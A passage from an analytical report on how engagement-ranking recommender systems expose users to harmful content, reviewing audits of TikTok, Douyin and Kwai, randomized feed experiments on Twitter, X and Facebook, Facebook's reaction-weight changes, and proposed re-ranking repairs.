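These error rates matter more in a real feed, where mental health is a less common subject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 videos are about it. The classifier would flag about 44 of those and 247 of the rest, so roughly 85% of its flags would be wrong. The share may have been lower in the actual runs, which used a stricter threshold and also required a negative tone. It may also have been lower because many videos in the hand check were about related subjects, which are harder to distinguish from mental health than football is.

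AutoLike likes whatever its classifier flags, and TikTok may respond with more of the same, so false flags can widen the gap between the steered feed and the control. If the software only counted videos, false flags would appear in both feeds and tend to make them look more alike. Suppose the control receives five real matches and ten false ones, and the steered feed receives 30 flagged videos. Those 30 may be 20 real matches and ten false ones, or five real matches and 25 false ones, and the classifier's count would be the same. Like the platform, the red team is selecting hard on a proxy, in this case the classifier's flags.

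A correctly classified video is not necessarily harmful. AutoLike, like *Deadly by Design*, can count videos about recovery. One of its examples of negative eating-disorder content shows someone describing how hard it is to recover without support from family and friends.

The same problem affects software that steers away from harm. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026) ran 18 conditions on YouTube with 1,000 software accounts each. In some conditions, a classifier moved videos with harmful-looking titles and descriptions down the list before the simulated user chose one. The same classifier then measured how much harmful content YouTube recommended. If a violent video has an innocent title, the classifier leaves it near the top, the simulated user may watch it, and the classifier later counts it as harmless.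 The measured reduction, from 4.70% to 4.16% across all the interventions, could therefore be too large.

A better classifier helps, but it needs to be tested on videos like those in the feed. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decide which videos 68 accounts should watch and like. It identified the topic correctly in 95–98% of tests on 350 hand-labelled videos. The researchers had used those same videos to choose the model and its instructions, and had found many of them through direct searches such as "proof earth is flat", so accuracy on ordinary recommendations is probably lower.

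They also found that persistent liking did not always lead to worse content. When accounts liked both cooking videos and videos on a disputed subject, TikTok favoured cooking over vaccines and climate change, but it reinforced the accounts' interest in American politics.

Human checks are most useful after a search, because the search may have collected errors that were rare in the original test set. Raters should label random samples of both flagged and unflagged videos, from the steered feed and from the control, without knowing which feed each came from. Suppose the software flags 200 of 1,000 videos, and raters find harm in 60 of 100 flagged videos and in five of 100 unflagged ones. The estimate is then 120 harmful videos among the 200 flagged and 40 among the 800 unflagged, for a total of 160, or 16%. Checking only the flagged videos would miss those 40, a quarter of the total.

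### Scrolling and searching on TikTok

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) compared TikTok's feed with its search results in France, Italy and Sweden. In each country they ran three accounts for each of the ages 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos across all the accounts. Around the start of January 2026, the accounts only scrolled. In April they scrolled, searched for terms linked to harm (such as "casino" and "lose weight"), and scrolled again.

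Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified a sample of the videos using eight still frames and the text of each. It applied 13 categories based on TikTok's rules and produced 5,227 usable classifications. This cost about $50, including a second test with full videos. It classified 35–56% of search results as harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations of country and age, this was 1.5 to 7.5 times the rate in the feed just before the search. The exceptions were the Italian accounts aged 13 and 16, whose feeds were already at 44% and 34%. After the search, the feed returned to roughly its earlier level.

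Searches for harmful subjects naturally find more harmful videos. The more informative findings are that harmful videos were not much rarer in 13-year-olds' results than in adults', and that TikTok showed no visible warning. The feed's quick return to normal is less reassuring because the script paused for no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little sign that the user wanted what the searches had found. A teenager who watched the results to the end might get a different feed afterwards.

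Gemini's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of native-speaker annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini flagged 52 of the 100 videos that the annotators judged harmful and 24 of the 190 that they did not. The annotators' own kappa was 0.54 before they discussed their disagreements, so many cases were hard for people too. Gemini also refused to judge about 1.1% of videos, and among search results this affected nudity the most, so the method undercounts some of the most explicit content.

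Saffari and Pierri conclude that Italian accounts had the highest exposure at every age. This is true of the January scrolling, when Gemini flagged 48.6% of the videos shown to Italian 19-year-olds. But in the April feed before the searches, the rate for the same group was 6.9%, and Italian 40-year-olds had a lower rate than 40-year-olds in the other two countries. A sevenfold change within four months is about as large as the biggest effect of searching, so a ranking of countries based on one fortnight is not very reliable.

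In an earlier pilot, *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested whether TikTok shows less harmful content to children than to adults. They ran ten Italian accounts registered as 13-year-olds and ten registered as just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos in four days. GPT-4o classified the videos from their descriptions alone and flagged a median of 2.3% as harmful in the youth feeds and 3.4% in the adult feeds, although two youth accounts reached about 14% and 25%. When one account of each kind searched for harmful subjects, GPT-4o flagged about 28% of the results for both.

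Xue and colleagues took this as a sign that TikTok may not meaningfully protect younger users, but their human labels suggest otherwise. Three Italian speakers labelled 50 videos from each age group, half of them from searches, and judged 26 of the adults' videos harmful but only 15 of the youths'. If the videos were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The raters agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's harmful flags, and errors that frequent can make two different feeds look the same.

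### Imitating teenagers on Douyin and Kwai

In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video service. They based their test accounts on a survey of 683 pupils aged 12 to 17 at two schools. For each of the ages 13, 15 and 17, one account had no history, and three others first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos, such as scenes of school life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. They registered the youngest accounts as 14 because the platforms require proof of identity below that age.

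The software then requested a video every 4 to 8 seconds and took a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 30 videos. The accounts imitated a teenager's pace and early interests but not their reactions. Most of the pupils said they liked videos, and over 70% said they swiped harmful ones away, but after setup the accounts treated every video the same. Zhou and colleagues chose this partly to avoid promoting harmful videos, though it made the accounts somewhat less realistic.

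The study covered 186,727 videos, of which 168,165 appeared in ordinary feeds. A classifier judged 10,268 of the videos in ordinary feeds potentially harmful, which gives the headline rate of 6.11%. More than half of the videos judged potentially harmful were in a category for sexualised images of minors, ranging from suggestive dancing to nudity.

In tests, versions of the classifier wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 4.6% of harmless videos. On a test of 1,000 new videos, it wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones and caught 98% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a feed with nothing harmful in it would appear to be 4.3% harmful, and the 6.11% would correspond to a true rate of only about 1.9%. This correction is rough because the errors may differ on the full collection, but when harm is rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the measured rate.

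For two accounts the researchers followed over time, the flagged share fell from 14.6% and 12.9% in July 2025 to 2.9% and 3.1% in October, after a national crackdown on harmful content involving minors. A constant error rate cannot explain such a large fall, but other changes at the platforms might have contributed. The October figures are below the classifier's measured rate of false flags, so it is unclear how much harmful content remained.

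In one test, Zhou and colleagues deliberately looked for behaviour that makes a feed worse. An account browsed the comments on more than 50 harmful videos without liking or writing anything. The classifier had flagged 4% of the feed in October. It flagged 32% on the day of the test and 51% the next day, and the share fell to 12–13% within six days. The classifier's measured rate of false flags is too low to explain the 51%, but they ran the test only once, with one account. Repeating it with ten accounts, and having ten others browse comments on harmless videos, would show whether the harmful videos caused the rise.

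They also tested the platforms' Youth Mode and found no harmful videos among the 8,551 they checked. The true rate is therefore below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, if the videos were independent and no harmful ones were missed. Only 31–42% of the pupils, depending on age, had the mode switched on.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

All these studies had only black-box access, so none can show how much of the harm comes from the learned reward. They also define and detect harm differently.

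| Study | Platform | What judged the videos | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | TikTok | Text classifier | Sad content about mental health | 2–3 times the control |
| Saffari and Pierri | TikTok | Gemini, from frames and text | 13 kinds of harm | 22.5–48.6% in January feeds, 35–56% in searches |
| Xue and colleagues | TikTok | GPT-4o, from descriptions | 13 kinds of harm | Medians of 2.3% and 3.4% in feeds, about 28% in searches |
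| Zhou and colleagues | Douyin and Kwai | Specially trained video model | Harm that involves or targets teenagers | 6.11% in feeds |
| Li and colleagues | YouTube | Text classifier | Physical, sexual and hate-related harm | 8.48% on the home page, 0.93% in Up Next |

The percentages mean little on their own. The two TikTok studies with 13 categories both used Italian accounts registered as 13-year-olds and nearly the same definitions of harm, but one reports a median of 2.3% harmful videos in the accounts' feeds and the other 27.9%. TikTok may have changed between the studies, but one study's model was given only descriptions of the videos while the other's was also given pictures, and a suggestive video can have a harmless description. Saffari and Pierri found that even giving Gemini the full video instead of eight frames and text raised the rates by 3 to 12 percentage points.

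The figure for Douyin and Kwai is lower than most of the TikTok figures, but it is based on a narrower definition. A suggestive video of an adult would count in the TikTok studies but might not in the Chinese one, which covered videos that feature or target minors. AutoLike's result is a multiple, so it would be the same whether sad mental-health videos rose from 1% to 2% of a feed or from 20% to 40%.

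To rank platforms fairly, researchers would need to run accounts that behave identically, in the same weeks, and use the same human raters. Zhou and colleagues came closest when they ran matching accounts on the Chinese services Kwai and Douyin and used one classifier for both. The classifier flagged 3.70% of videos on Kwai and 2.65% on Douyin, but a slightly higher rate of false flags on Kwai would be enough to produce that difference.

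## Field experiments that change the ranking rule

Finding a harmful post in a feed does not show that engagement ranking put it there. Suppose a viewer follows someone who posted a clip insulting the viewer's home town, and X ranks the clip near the top because the system predicts that the viewer will reply. If the clip is ten minutes old, a feed that lists the newest posts from followed accounts would show it too. The red team has found a real failure, but switching to that feed would not prevent it.

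Let H₁(u) be the harm in user u's feed under engagement ranking and H₀(u) the harm under some other rule. Then

effect of engagement ranking on u = H₁(u) − H₀(u)

Researchers randomly assign people to one of two ranking rules and compare the group averages, because nobody can observe the same person under both rules in the same month. In large groups, other differences between people tend to cancel out, so the gap between the averages estimates the average effect of using one rule instead of the other. The size of the effect depends on the comparison rule, so a ranking that looks harmful beside a chronological feed may look harmless beside a random one.

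### Twitter's ranking and the newest tweets

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected ranked and chronological Twitter feeds from the same people at the same moment for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The participants were American adults from a website for paid online tasks who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both lists.

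Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also said whether political tweets were hostile to the other side. Over four rounds, 806 people supplied 1,730 sets of ratings.

Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger and 44% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 37% of those in the feed of newest tweets. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Both feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the ranking changed which political tweets people saw more than how many. GPT-4's labels, based only on the tweets' text, showed the same pattern of anger and hostility.

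Readers said they did not want 22% of the ranked political tweets, compared with 16% of the newest political tweets. Across all subjects, they wanted slightly more of the ranked tweets (65%) than of the newest ones (63%). Engagement therefore conflicted with readers' stated wishes only for political tweets.

This design compares whole feeds, so the extra anger may not come from the learned reward alone. The ranked feed included more tweets from strangers and more from Elon Musk, whose tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked lists (about 8% of the total) and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's posts, which Musk denied. Within the ranked feed, Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in anger between higher and lower positions. This is weak evidence against a link between score and anger, because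 all ten tweets had come near the top of a much longer list.

### Ranking by what readers say they want

The researchers also used the ratings to build a new feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets available. A wanted tweet scored 1, an unwanted one scored −1 and any other tweet scored 0. Each feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Another version broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility.

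| | Newest tweets | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Readers' preference, −1 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Ranking by stated preference removed about three quarters of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, but it also made the feed more one-sided. Hostility fell mainly because readers rejected tweets that attacked their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers also saw fewer tweets from political opponents. The version with the tie-break greatly reduced hostility without this side effect.

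The jump in readers' preference comes partly from the experiment's design, which used the same answers to rank the tweets and to measure the result. A platform would have to predict those answers for posts that nobody had rated. The model making those predictions would be a new learned reward, and a red team could search for posts that it overrates.

### Random feeds in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) used random assignment on a much larger scale. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users in India. In February 2023 it switched off personalisation for 2 million users and kept it on for a comparison group of 6 million. The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users of the Hindi service. A post counted as toxic if Perspective, Google's classifier for abusive language, scored its text above 0.2 out of 1. Most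 of the toxic content in political posts was anti-Muslim.

To create the random feed, engineers replaced each user's learned preferences with random numbers centred on the average user's preferences. This randomised the personal part of each post's score but probably kept much of the effect of its average appeal, so a toxic post predicted to appeal strongly to almost everyone could still have ranked well. The experiment therefore tests personalisation more directly than it tests engagement ranking as a whole.

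Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts over the month, about 14 instead of 19. They also saw fewer posts of any kind, 212 instead of 247. By these figures, roughly half the reduction came from seeing fewer posts and half from a smaller share of those posts being toxic. Time in the app fell by 35%, a drop few platforms would accept voluntarily.

The number of toxic posts shared fell by only 20%, so users shared toxic posts they saw at a higher average rate. Kalra estimates that this rate rose by 18%, although dividing total toxic shares by total toxic views gives a rise of about 10%. The proportion of shared posts that were toxic also rose slightly, by 0.12 percentage points from 7%. The study uses an invented user to illustrate how the number of toxic shares can fall while the proportion rises.

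| | Personalised feed | Random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 5 | 2 |
| Toxic posts shared | 2 | 1 |
| Other posts shared | 7 | 3 |
| Toxic proportion of all shares | 22% | 25% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | 40% | 50% |

This user shares half as many toxic posts as before, and fewer than half as many other posts. A regulator who looked only at the 22% and 25% would miss the drop in toxic posts and conclude that the random feed had made things worse.

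Kalra interprets the higher sharing rate as users seeking out content that suits their tastes. Searches can explain little of the increase, because they supplied only 0.01% of the posts people viewed. The rate could also rise if users kept sharing the same number of hostile posts while seeing fewer of them. Someone who forwards one a day to a WhatsApp group shares a fifth of them when the feed offers five a day, and half when it offers two.

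The average also combines opposite effects. Kalra divided users into five groups by how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment. In the most toxic group, random posts cut views of toxic posts by 49%, from 38 a month to about 19. In the least toxic group, those views rose from 10 to 13. Personalisation had been showing some users more toxic posts than random selection would, and others fewer. Users with the most toxic feeds also reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have found similar posts.

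### Five alternatives to the usual ranking

A random feed is useful for research but unattractive as a product. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings intended to reduce conflict or inform users, three of them chosen through a competition. A browser extension intercepted the first 30 to 50 items that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a participant's computer and changed the list before it appeared. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual ones, and the final sample was 9,386 adults.

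The competing rankings were quite different:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
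- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests.

On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own) by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, news knowledge or well-being. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

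Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% test about 40% of the time. The polarisation result passes that test narrowly, so it would be weak evidence on its own. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar drop of 2.1 points, which makes the polarisation result more credible.

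Only *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* and *Add News* individually had statistically significant effects on polarisation, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three were in the same direction but not statistically significant. *Add News* did not improve people's knowledge of the news, and its users reported worse experiences.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The increase suggests that X's usual ranking was not maximising time on the site, at least on computers. The study's subtitle includes the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits X better than Facebook or Reddit.

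The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. The rankings that only reordered posts were also limited to items the platforms had already selected. Both limits probably made the effects smaller than those a platform could achieve.

### What switching a ranking off can miss

During the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics also experimented with moving Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about such results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

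Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no significant effect on those opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and users generally keep following such accounts after they turn the ranking off, so a chronological feed can still reflect earlier ranking. The Twitter comparison has the same problem, since users may have followed some of the accounts in the chronological lists only because the ranking had recommended them. If those accounts were angrier than average, Milli and colleagues underestimated the ranking's total effect.

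Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed respond differently to political posts for reasons the survey didn't measure. The experiment shows that ranking can influence people, but not that it harms them, because a conservative shift is not a harm in itself.

### Ranking or demand

User demand explains only part of the hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, although platforms often argue that people see hostile posts because they want them. The accounts users chose to follow explain some of it, since 37% of the political tweets in the chronological lists were already hostile. Users' stated preferences explain why attacks on the other side remained when the researchers ranked tweets by preference. But neither explains why Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets that readers were less likely to want.

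Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the feeds of 715 Americans in 2024 (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). They compared each person's stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from followed accounts broadly matched the person's values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, X's ranking tended to promote ones that expressed values the person held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

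Replies may be responsible for the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and X gives a predicted reply more weight than a predicted like. But the evidence is limited. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would make only about 65 replies. They also did not vary the reply weight, so they could not test whether it caused the mismatch.

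User demand plays a larger part on TipTop, where the people with the most toxic feeds kept sharing toxic posts when they saw fewer of them. But personalisation had roughly doubled their exposure, so their tastes and the ranking both contributed. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. That estimate comes from a model which assumes that each user's personalised feed contains exactly the proportion of toxic posts they prefer. The model therefore rules out a feed that shows people more abuse than they want, as Twitter's seems to have done with political tweets.

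### Average effects and worst cases

An average effect of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed by 0.03, or that 1% of people changed by 3 standard deviations (a very large amount) and nobody else changed.

Experiments of this size can't rule out rarer severe harms either. If a ranking severely harmed one user in 10,000, a sample of 9,386 would contain about one such person on average, with a 39% chance of containing none. Recruitment can also exclude the people most at risk. The Twitter study and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge enrolled only adults, so their results can't contradict tests in which accounts for 13-year-olds received videos about suicide.

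An experiment estimates the mean of H₁(u) − H₀(u) across its participants, whereas a red team looks for the worst case. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new ranking cuts the number of harmful posts that each of 1,000 users sees in a month from 20 to 15, but sends three of them 100 extra posts encouraging suicide. The average falls from 20 to 15.3, a 23.5% improvement, but a red team's search would find that the worst case had become far worse. Counting posts obscures this because it weights a rude joke and a post encouraging suicide equally.

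None of these field experiments searched for the worst posts or compared individual posts' scores with their harm. A red team could therefore find harmful posts that score highly even when the average effect is small, but finding them wouldn't show that the average user is worse off.

Researchers can still test the cause of a particular discovery. On a live service, they could create 100 accounts with the history that led to the harmful feed, assign half at random to a chronological feed, and compare what the two groups see over the following week. That would test the whole ranking, as the Twitter study did. To test one weight, they could use the code X released in August 2026 to score the same posts for the same history, once with the published reply weight and once with a lower one. If the harmful post made the top 50 only with the published weight, that weight would have helped cause its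 selection. The field experiments did not isolate the weights in this way. Facebook changed its weights in 2018, but changing a live service also affects what people post, and a rescoring test leaves out that effect.

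## Repairs, retests and legal duties to test

Facebook has made this kind of change on a live service. In 2018 it raised the weights on comments and reshares. Its staff measured what the new ranking promoted, and in 2020 the company lowered some of the weights. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that reporters obtained in 2021.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), as head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the feed would favour posts that people were likely to discuss with friends, show fewer posts from publishers and businesses, and keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. He cited research that found passive viewing worse for well-being than contact with other people.

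According to internal memos described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared users might eventually leave. The new formula gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

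In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. The change had worked by those measures, but when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Meanwhile, publishers and political parties were learning which posts scored well, as a red team would, but they were doing it to win an audience. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to object, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from parties in several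 countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

Facebook's staff measured the harm and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They traced part of the problem to a term that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if it materially reduced interactions.

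*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes a fault that weakened another repair. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion and would stay at the top of the feed even after halving. A plain weighted sum of probabilities can't get that large, so Facebook's score must have included something else, perhaps predicted numbers of comments. Capping scores before halving them would have made the demotion effective.

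### Cutting the angry reaction to zero

One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed a lower weight that year, but at the last minute the company dropped the plan for a worldwide change. The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth over time.

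| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off, but they give no figures for the reductions. The cut may also not explain the whole improvement, because Facebook changed other weights in the same period. It raised the weights for the love and sad reactions and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes.

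This repair plausibly reduced engagement very little. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three actions. Such a weight hardly affects total engagement but can decide the rank of the few posts that enrage many people. Reshares and comments contributed far more to the score, so the result doesn't show that Zuckerberg was wrong to expect the wider change to reduce engagement.

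The company mostly answered a broader accusation. Zuckerberg wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* that Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. He also asked why polarisation was rising in the United States but flat or falling in many other countries where people used social media just as heavily. Clegg (2021) denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. He did not discuss the ranking weights.

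Even if Facebook is right that it did not cause America's divisions, it could have promoted misinformation by giving an angry reaction five points in its ranking. Its later cuts to those points support its staff's view that it did. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says its ranking still predicts comments and conversations but now also uses surveys in which users say whether a post was "worth your time".

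Facebook's staff could see the reward and had a separate measure of harm. But they learned of the failures described in these documents from monitoring and complaints after launch. A deliberate search before launch might have found them.

### Re-ranking by comparing items

Lowering a weight, adversarial training against small edits, and per-item centring each make one kind of failure less likely, but none of them adds an estimate of harm to the score.

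In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge harm directly. The model reads two items from a list at a time and decides which is more harmful, or that both are harmless. An item gets a point each time the model picks it as more harmful, and the items with the most points go to the bottom. Items that never get a point can keep their original order.

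A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, which makes 380 comparisons. X's 1,700 candidates would need almost 2.9 million. The method is therefore practical only for a short list that another ranker has already chosen.

Oak and colleagues built lists of 20 YouTube videos, of which 10% to 50% were harmful. Their main measure gives the first position a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and adds up the weights of the harmless videos. They rescale the total so that 0 means all the harmful videos come first and 1 means all the harmless ones do. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reordered the lists using a written definition of harm, the score rose from about 0.87 to 0.95 for lists with 10% harmful videos, and from 0.49 to 0.74 for lists with half. Two commercial classifiers did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the same method with Llama 2 did worse than OpenAI's classifier.

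The original lists were in random order, so the experiment can't show how much the repair would reduce engagement. Starting from lists ordered by predicted engagement would have made that measurable. Re-ranking also removes nothing, so a user who scrolls through all 20 videos sees the same ten harmful ones as before. Because the model processes only text, an uploader could disguise a dangerous video with a mild description.

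### Harm that arrives late

Some harm becomes visible only weeks after a recommendation. If a platform penalises the content for a while and then lets the penalty fade, the same content can spread again. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, calls this replay and proposes that the platform keep a lasting record of where harm occurred.

Each part of the network has a trace G, which rises after harm and then fades, and a scar H, which grows when G passes a threshold and doesn't fade. The platform multiplies the chance of sending content into that part by

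exp(−w_G G − w_H H)

with a lower limit, and then rescales all the chances so that they add up to 1. Suppose w_H is 2 and the scar in a harmful area is 0.5 higher than elsewhere, with equal traces. The odds of content entering that area fall to e⁻¹, or 37%, of what they were, so a 20% chance becomes about 8%.

Hiremath tested this on simulated networks of 250 nodes. An item spread for 500 steps, with the harm signal arriving 50 steps late. After a 200-step pause, the same item began spreading again. Its second peak was 98% as high as the first without the gate on exposure, and 33% as high with it. The gated system kept 82% of the reward earned by a system that ignored harm. A rival method that blocked risky actions, tuned to keep the same reward, lowered the second peak only to 78% of the first.

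The gate produced this improvement. Training the recommender to remember harm did almost nothing, since the version trained with the same record and penalties but without the gate reached 98%. Switching the gate off only for the second showing brought the peak back to 91%. However, the test froze the recommender between the two showings, whereas a real one might learn to avoid the item.

The gate was also less selective than the paper suggests. Total reach in the second showing fell to 36% of its earlier level, and reach in the sensitive area fell to 31%. People outside that area must therefore have lost almost as much exposure, and the 82% figure does not include that loss. If the platform wrongly blames a community, a lasting record could also keep reducing that community's exposure long afterwards. Letting the scars fade slowly raised the second peak only slightly, to 38%.

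### Harm outside the platform

Chee and colleagues start with a recommender that never shows anything harmful. Users can still ignore its suggestions and look for something themselves, so

probability of harm = (1 − p) × q

where p is the chance that the user accepts a recommendation and q is the chance that a choice made elsewhere is harmful. If tastes never change, q is fixed, and the recommender minimises harm by maximising clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for harm to its objective then makes no difference to the best policy.

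The result changes if people come to prefer content similar to what they have just consumed. Suppose p is 80% and q is 10%, so the probability of harm is 2%. A run of strict dieting videos, all within the platform's rules, raises p to 85% but also makes the viewer more interested in starvation advice, which raises q to 30%. The probability of harm is now 4.5%, but a red team that checked only the feed would find no harmful videos.

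One repair is to alternate between estimating the user's tastes and choosing the best recommendations for those tastes. Chee and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the best one, because each round of choices treats tastes as fixed. Their method calculates how recommendations will shift tastes, and favours items that users will come to like but that differ from harmful ones.

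In their test on science fiction films, this method had a click probability of 81% and a harm probability of 3.7%, compared with 75% and 5.4% for a policy that assumed fixed tastes. It did better than every other method on both measures in four of five genres. In the fifth, fantasy, one other method got slightly more clicks for the same harm.

The repair therefore reduced engagement little or not at all, but the model makes this easier than it would be in practice. The recommender is given data on which outside items are harmful and how fast each kind of item changes a user's tastes, while real platforms have little data on what people look up elsewhere. The test also counted any film with a "severe" rating in a parental guide as harmful, even for adults.

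### When the repair becomes the target

A repair changes which content scores best, and creators can then search again. Suppose the platform with the two clips cuts its reply weight from 10 to 3. The leaking tap clip now scores 0.73 and the insulting clip 0.72. If the maker of the insulting clip adds a cliffhanger that raises the chance of a full watch from 25% to 30%, it scores 0.82 and ranks first again. Retesting the original clip would show that the repair worked but miss this new failure, which only a new search would find. The results of a new search are hard to interpret on their own because the catalogue may have changed as well as the ranking, as with YouTube's partial improvement on eating disorder videos.

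Safety controls can also become targets. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied a recommender designed to keep the average share of unwanted items below a limit, α. A model predicts how likely each user is to press "Not Interested" on each item. The system removes items above a risk cut-off and fills the gaps with items that the user has already seen and not flagged. It chooses the loosest cut-off for which

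Q/(Q + 1) × F + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

where Q is the number of users in a calibration sample and F is the average share of their recommended items that they flag.

The same cut-off applies to everyone, so a group can tighten it by flagging videos that nobody else minds. In the data from Kuaishou, users flag only about 0.002% of what they see. If 1% of users each flagged 1% of their videos, they would produce about five times as many flags as everyone else combined.

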